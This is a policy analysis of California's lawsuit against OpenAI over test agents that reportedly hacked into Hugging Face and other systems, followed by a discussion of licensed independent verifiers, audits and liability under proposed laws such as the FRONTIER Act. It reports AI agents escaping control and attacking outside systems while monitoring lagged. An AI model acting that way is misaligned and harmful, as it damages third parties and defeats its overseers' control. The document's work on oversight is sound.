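OpenAI says California is singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. NPR confirms that Anthropic and Meta found their systems had also hacked into places they shouldn't have. OpenAI's complaint raises a fair point about even enforcement, and it may help the company argue that even a careful developer could have such an incident, but it doesn't make a false statement true. The comparison could even hurt OpenAI if other developers had the same trouble and didn't claim constant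 oversight.

OpenAI also says it has been open since July. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to invest more in stopping misbehaving agents. These steps can't correct what customers believed before July, but they could persuade a judge that a broad injunction isn't necessary. They also make it harder to infer that OpenAI set out to hide its problems.

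Each side accuses the other of misdescribing the investigation. California says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Myrow (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it briefed the attorney general's office several times and didn't stonewall. OpenAI also told her that it hadn't identified another incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face. The state disputes this, pointing to the Australian incident.

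No court has ruled on any of this. The case is only weeks old, and most of the public account of what OpenAI did comes from OpenAI or from officials suing it.

### Proving that "strict controls" was false

California has to start with the exact words OpenAI used, when it said them and to whom. Bonta's office describes the assurances as "strict controls and constant oversight", but that is the office's summary. A promise in a launch post such as "we monitor our tests" would be easier to defend than one such as "a person watches every test at all times".

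The state then has to show what the public would understand by the words. "Strict" is vague, and OpenAI could say that strict controls sometimes fail. Whether eighty losses of control disprove the claim depends on how many test sessions the company ran. If it ran a million, it lost control in fewer than 1 in 10,000, and if it ran 800, in 1 in 10. "Constant oversight" is easier to disprove, because it implies that someone or something was watching throughout. An attack that lasted more than two days before an outsider raised the alarm is strong evidence against it.

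Finally, the state must show what was true when OpenAI made the statement. OpenAI's February system card disclosed that the company monitored its internal coding agents asynchronously, meaning that it checked their activity afterwards and couldn't reliably prevent harm. California could use this to show that OpenAI knew the limits of its oversight, while OpenAI could use it to show that it had told the public. But a disclosure in fine print may not correct a more prominent claim, and the system card didn't cover every kind of test.

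Some of the evidence comes from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face has its own logs, and the researchers from METR and Redwood who visited OpenAI in July and August described weaknesses in its monitoring. After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Outside logs can prove that agents escaped, but they can't show who at OpenAI was on duty, which alerts appeared on their screens, or whether anyone had warned that the test environment was insecure.

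The state needs OpenAI's records to establish those facts, and it still bears the burden of proof. In the 2003 *King Bio* case, a California appeals court held that a private plaintiff must prove that an advertisement is false and can't make the advertiser prove it true. State law lets the attorney general, unlike private plaintiffs, demand the evidence behind certain factual advertising claims, but this helps little if the company sends blog posts instead of its records.

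A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents and its witnesses answer questions under oath. A judge can order OpenAI to produce monitoring logs and punish it for refusing. The 15 attorneys general had prepared for this in August, when they asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, including earlier incidents and staff complaints about safeguards, and warned of court sanctions if material disappeared.

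Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". The public might not see all of it, since courts often let companies keep trade secrets and security details confidential. Myrow adds that court cases still reveal a lot about how technology companies work, unless the companies settle before trial.

California could also win without proving that any statement was false. The nuisance claim depends on whether OpenAI's testing unreasonably endangered the public, and the Unfair Competition Law covers unfair and unlawful practices as well as deceptive ones. If the judge decides the case on those grounds, OpenAI may have to change how it tests its models without a ruling on whether it described its tests truthfully.

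## Would licensing private verifiers make safety claims more reliable?

California is suing OpenAI partly to get records that would show whether the company described its testing truthfully. Several US proposals would have licensed private assessors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), read such records before anything went wrong.

### How the scheme works

For Alder's developer, it would go roughly like this:

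1. The government sets an outcome, such as adequate protection against catastrophic risk, but doesn't prescribe the tests.
2. Private firms apply for licences and explain how they would judge whether a developer achieves that outcome.
3. The developer picks a licensed firm and pays it.
4. The firm reads records, questions staff and reports what it finds.
5. The government can take the licence away from a firm that does poor work.

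The idea of licensing private verifiers comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto. She and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in April 2023, according to King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Dean Ball later argued for a version he calls "private governance", which he likens to bank supervision, and that the nonprofit Fathom turned it into model legislation.

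Supporters of licensing think that legislators understand frontier AI less well than the labs do, and that any tests they wrote into law would soon be outdated. The second point is hard to dispute, since OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified about two years after publishing it. Verifiers who compete for work could change their methods without waiting for a new law.

Hadfield's version requires developers to buy oversight, while Fathom's state campaign made it voluntary and offered legal protection in return. Axios' *Bill spotlight* explains that a company could choose to have an IVO certify that it met a heightened standard of care in some area, such as children's safety. California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have shielded certified developers from tort liability, meaning lawsuits by people they harm. That bill failed, but Connecticut enacted a milder version in spring 2026 as a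 multi-year pilot. The governor signed it despite a tech trade group's request for a veto, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The federal version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which goes back to compulsion.

| Scheme | Who licenses the verifier | Who chooses and pays | What the verifier checks | What the developer gains |
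|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut pilot (enacted) | The consumer-protection department, which may approve up to five IVOs | Typically the developer | Whether the developer achieves the required safety outcomes | Help in court, but not full protection |
| California's SB 813 (failed) | The state attorney general | Typically the developer | Whether the developer meets the private body's standards | A shield from tort liability |
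| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text (proposed) | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department | The developer | Whether the developer's policies and practices keep catastrophic risk acceptable | No liability shield, since the largest developers must take part anyway |

### Following a policy and having a good one

The FRONTIER Act began with three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its July text separates the question of whether a developer follows its safety policy from the question of whether the policy is any good, a distinction that a phrase like "independently audited" doesn't make.

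Every "large" frontier developer would need an annual compliance audit. These are companies that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. An outside auditor would compare the company's conduct with its published frontier AI framework and describe any material departures. The auditor would need demonstrated competence but no licence. Illinois has already enacted a law requiring annual independent compliance audits starting in 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*.

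"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate. King compares the two jobs to grading an essay, where it is quick to see that a student answered the question but takes a lot of work to judge whether the argument holds up.

Suppose Alder's framework requires two days of testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, and the developer tests for exactly two days. The compliance auditor would find nothing wrong, but the IVO could report that two days isn't enough. The claim that "an outside auditor confirmed we followed our safety framework" would be true in either case, so a reader needs to know which kind of check took place.

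The IVO would report at least every six months. The developer would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems, which is more than most outside evaluators have had. The IVO would send the report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no formal chance to soften it first. If the IVO later decided that a favourable finding no longer held, perhaps because a model had gained new abilities, it would have seven days to file a supplement. This requirement deals fairly well with findings that go out of date.

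The standard itself is odd. The bill defines risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Read as a comparison of expected values, with benefits B, a probability of disaster p and a loss L, the test is

B > p × L

If Alder 4 were forecast to bring $50 billion in benefits and the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the model could pass with a 4% chance of causing it. These figures are invented, and an IVO might apply the test more strictly. But few people who read that a verifier had found a model's risk "acceptable" would guess that this could mean a 4% chance of such a disaster. The definition also makes the verdict depend on a forecast of benefits, and developers tend to be optimistic about those.

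If an IVO recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to say what it planned to do, and the IVO would then give an opinion on the plan. The bill sets no fine for rejecting the advice, though later regulations could require corrective action. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to be able to close gaps earlier. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, says more generally in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. But a finding can help make public claims more reliable even if the developer ignores it, because the developer could hardly call its safeguards "rigorous" in a launch post while its own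 website carried a report listing their flaws.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This could also weaken the independent verification organizations (IVOs), because a verifier who asks for "all records of failed tests" depends on someone admitting that the records exist.

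### What the November revision changed

The July text would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as examples of the laws the text targeted. The text would have left general consumer law in place, so California could still have brought a case like the one against OpenAI.

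On 19 November Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal standard a minimum instead of a maximum, so states could keep or pass laws that protect people more. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. The revision still relies on IVOs. Hashim and colleagues report that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July version with her, hasn't formally joined her on the revision.

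The change matters for public claims because the July bill's ban on false statements is narrow. It covers only the report that a developer must publish with each new model, and only statements that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading. SB 53's ban goes well beyond such reports, and with a federal floor, Californians should keep that wider protection. The federal penalty could be much larger, however, because although both maximums are $1 million per violation, the federal bill counts each day of a continuing violation separately. If a court decided that a false sentence violated the law for as long as it stayed online, the penalty for 30 days could reach $30 million.

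### Developers would hire their own referees

The main objection is that an IVO's income depends on the companies it judges. AI Frontiers calls this a key design flaw in all three schemes. Gujarat's polluting plants also chose and paid their auditors, who reported emissions suspiciously close to the legal limit.

The small number of customers makes the problem worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. If three IVOs divided five clients among them, at least one IVO would have no more than one client. Losing that client would put it out of business unless it had other work, so it would have much more to lose by annoying a client than an accountant with two hundred clients would.

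King replies that competition rewards good work, because no developer wants a verifier with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but thorough inspection is slow, and a developer may be happy with a verifier known for being quick and agreeable. Verifiers compete to satisfy the companies they inspect, because the people who rely on the findings don't get to choose the verifier.

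Supporters put more weight on the threat of losing a licence. The July text requires the government to revoke an IVO's licence if, for example, its methods become obsolete or a model it verified turns out not to meet the standard. The IVO can avoid revocation by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer failed to carry it out. This gives verifiers a good reason to report weaknesses, but it may also encourage them to list every conceivable doubt, which would make their reports less useful.

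A government also can't revoke a license for a failure nobody notices. If a lenient IVO had a 2% chance each year of a visible disaster at one of its clients, it would have about an 82% chance of avoiding one for ten years (0.98¹⁰). Its partners might reasonably care more about next year's contract than about that risk. And a government with only three licensed verifiers would hesitate to close one, since that verifier's clients would need to find another quickly.

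The bill's conflict-of-interest rules are sensible but incomplete. For compliance audits, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. For IVOs, the under secretary would write rules on funding and staff independence. Auditors and IVOs could still be swayed by the hope of repeat business. The July text doesn't stop a developer from replacing its IVO after a critical report, so the regulations would have to prevent that. A fixed term of several years that the developer couldn't end early without the government's consent would help more than additional disclosure requirements.

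### An auditor of auditors

Financial auditing has the same conflict, and Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in response in 2002, after the Enron scandal. The board's inspectors select audits, read the auditor's working papers and decide whether the evidence supported the auditor's opinion. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI based on this model.

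In its 2023 inspections, the board found that auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence in 46% of the audits it reviewed. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and weak evidence doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The figure still suggests that qualified, regulated auditors do inadequate work fairly often, two decades after the board began its work. It also shows that inspectors can find these failures before a company collapses.

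The FRONTIER Act's under secretary could do something similar. The office could demand an IVO's unredacted report and supporting material, and could order a further assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding. But the July text doesn't require regular inspections. It creates the under secretary's post in a one-sentence definition, and the only fees it provides for the office cover a register of developers. An official with a small staff and many rules to write might seldom review verifiers' working papers. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without truly independent verification and records made at the time, oversight begins too late. Inspectors need such records too, because they can't check a judgement that nobody wrote down.

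### Changing who picks and who pays

Gujarat's reforms suggest a more direct remedy, in which the government assigns verifiers at random and pays them from a common fund. Frontier developers could easily afford a levy to finance the fund, but random assignment is harder to arrange. With three verifiers, there are few to choose from, and one might lack expertise in biology or computer security. A new team could also need months to understand a developer's systems.

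The government could instead keep the main assignment as it is and send a second verifier to repeat part of the work. The July text probably already allows this through the power to order further assessments. Five developers with two reports each would produce ten reports a year. Repeating 20% of them, Gujarat's rate for pollution readings, would cover only two, too few to judge any one verifier reliably. It would be better to repeat a few randomly chosen findings from every report, such as one test of a safeguard and one claim about what the developer did. The second team shouldn't know the first team's answer, and its pay could depend partly on how accurate its own findings turn out to be.

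### Insurers and government inspectors

AI Frontiers proposes replacing this arrangement with mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money, so it has a reason to look closely and to charge more for poor safeguards. Insurance also indirectly rewards accuracy, because an insurer can often refuse to pay if the customer lied about something important when applying. A developer that exaggerated its testing might therefore have no coverage after an accident.

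Relying on insurers to reduce risk works much less well for catastrophes, because every policy has a limit. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the insurer's liability stops at $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. A rational insurer would spend no more than that on removing the risk, and $1 million is the bottom of the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a single audit at AAL-2, their second level of assurance. A higher compulsory limit would improve the incentive, if insurers were willing to sell the cover. Insurers also have no record of past AI catastrophes to base prices on, and no obvious reason to tell the public what they learn.

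The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and before internal use. Unlike private verifiers, these evaluators would have no contract to lose. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that with only about five labs, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. This is a strong argument, because the main benefit of the IVO model is supposed to be competition among verifiers, and five customers can't support much competition.

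Government evaluators also have weaknesses. Agencies struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and a government that wants its own country's AI companies to win may not welcome bad news about them. Licensing doesn't avoid political pressure either, as the same Commerce Department would decide which IVOs keep their licences. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current federal bills but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers might not start any sooner, because its licensing rules would be due after six months and developers would then have up to a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO.

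A proposal published on 30 November by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he also wants independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access". Combining government and private testing has some appeal, because private specialists could do most of the work while a small government team repeats a random sample of their tests.

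Developers may hire auditors before Congress decides whether to license them. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to engage external safety auditors. Those auditors will start work without a federal licensing system, and the phrase "independently audited" could start to appear in launch posts before there is an agreed definition of it.

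### What could a developer say?

Suppose a licensed IVO finds Alder's framework and practices adequate under the FRONTIER Act. Alder could fairly write, "In its March report, a federally licensed verifier, which we chose and paid, found that our safety practices met the legal standard for catastrophic risk." Its marketing department would prefer "Alder 4 is federally certified safe," which overstates the finding because the verifier assessed the developer's practices, not whether the model is safe.

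The short version is wrong in several ways. The government licensed the verifier but didn't approve the model. The verifier judged only how the company manages catastrophic risks, so its finding doesn't cover bad medical advice or harm to teenagers. Even for catastrophic risks, the legal standard is whether the benefits outweigh the risk, which isn't what most people mean by "safe".

The FTC could treat the short version as deceptive, and SB 53 might cover it as well. But the July text has no rule like the accreditation rule that stops companies from putting a management-system mark on a product. It requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of each IVO report within 30 days, with a high-level summary of the findings. The developer would presumably write that summary, which is the part journalists and customers are most likely to read. The IVO would have to alert the government if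 the developer's formal response to a report became misleading, but not if an advertisement misdescribed the IVO's findings.

Regulators could easily fix this by making licences require every IVO to write its own public summary and state which claims the finding does and doesn't support. Developers could then be allowed to mention the verifier only if they quote the summary in full. The IVO would also need permission to correct a client in public, which a confidentiality clause might otherwise prevent. The FRONTIER Act would already make developers publish some information about each new model in a machine-readable format to make model claims easier to verify, so it would be inconsistent to let them word the verifier's conclusion.

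### The effect of a liability benefit

Voluntary schemes need to offer some reward, or only companies confident of passing will apply. Some protection from liability can persuade a reluctant developer to let an outsider read its records, and the outsider may find claims that need correcting. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told Axios that certified companies would carry less risk than the industry standard.

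The benefit also gives developers more reason to cheat to get a favourable finding. The deterrence calculation for false advertising applies too, except that a developer caught deceiving its verifier would also lose the benefit. Suppose a developer would fail an honest assessment, and a certificate would save it an expected $20 million in damages. If the chance of discovery is 10%, its other losses from being caught would have to exceed $180 million to deter it. If the chance is 50%, they would have to exceed only $20 million. The effect on honesty therefore depends heavily on whether the scheme makes discovery more or less likely.

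Fully shielding certified developers from lawsuits probably makes false safety claims less likely to be discovered, because lawsuits are one of the few ways outsiders can see internal documents. Connecticut's version looks better in this respect. Certification helps a developer in court, but the developer may still have to defend its conduct. If the law also cancelled this benefit whenever a developer had misled its verifier, injured people and their lawyers would have a strong financial reason to look for false statements.

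Some proposals avoid the trade-off by making verification compulsory and leaving liability unchanged. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even when they comply with the new rules. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability for severe harms, without a blanket safe harbour, would give the other duties consequences.

The FRONTIER Act gives its legal protection to the verifier. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless someone who was seriously hurt, or the family of someone who died, proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A practical reason for this is that a firm with a few dozen staff couldn't pay for a disaster and might not enter the business if it had to. But the immunity would also cover an IVO that was merely careless. Making it liable for up to some multiple of its fees would let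 it survive a mistake and still give it a reason to check the developer's figures before signing.
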